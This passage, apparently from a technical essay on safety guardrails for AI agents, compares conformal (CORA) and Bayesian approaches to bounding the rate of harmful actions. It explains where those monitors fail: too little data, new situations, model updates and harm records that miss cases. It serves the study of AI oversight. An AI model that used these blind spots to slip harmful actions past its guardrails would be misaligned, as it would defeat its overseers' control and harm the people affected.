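Guaranteeing that harm is rare takes a lot of past data. As with the unsafe test flights, n labelled actions can't support a budget below 1/(n + 1), so a budget of one in a million needs at least 999,999 labelled actions. With fewer, the agent can't do anything on its own under *CORA*'s formula.

A long safe record does not rule out frequent disasters in a large deployment. By the same calculation as for the simulated systems, a million independent actions without a disaster are still consistent with a disaster rate of about 3 in a million. At that rate, a company whose agents take ten million actions a day would have about 30 disasters a day.

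New situations are harder still. If an agent that has only managed calendars gets access to a bank account, its old calibration data contain no payments, so reweighting can't help, just as it couldn't with snow. The classifier may still give a dangerous payment a high score, but the guarantee doesn't depend on whether it does.

An agent's behaviour also changes when its developers update the model behind it. Suppose the old version caused harm at exactly the budgeted rate of 1%. If the new version proposes harmful actions twice as often and the guardrail catches the same share, the rate of harm doubles to 2%. Adaptive conformal methods would lower the threshold only after somebody had reported the harm. That delay may be acceptable for misfiled documents, but not for irreversible harm.

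In principle, the Bayesian guardrail works better because its theories can describe an agent that changes and can predict a harm that has never happened. The dependent-data bound allows for changes in the agent, and the billing theory predicts harm from deleting a folder that nobody has deleted before.

Data barely change the probability of a theory that predicts rare, unprecedented disasters. Suppose two engineers compare the theory that each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with the theory that disasters can't happen. One gives the first theory a prior of 1%, and the other gives it 0.01%. After 1,000 safe actions, their posteriors are about 0.9% and 0.009%, still a hundredfold apart. The posterior for an unprecedented harm therefore depends mostly on the prior, and held-out data can't show which engineer is right.

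Both approaches also depend on accurate records of harm. If the records miss half of the harmful actions at random, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the error. Bengio and colleagues point out that a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data can't separate them until the recording fails. With a small enough α, the cautious guardrail very probably keeps both theories until then, and it blocks an action if either theory gives that action too high a chance of harm.
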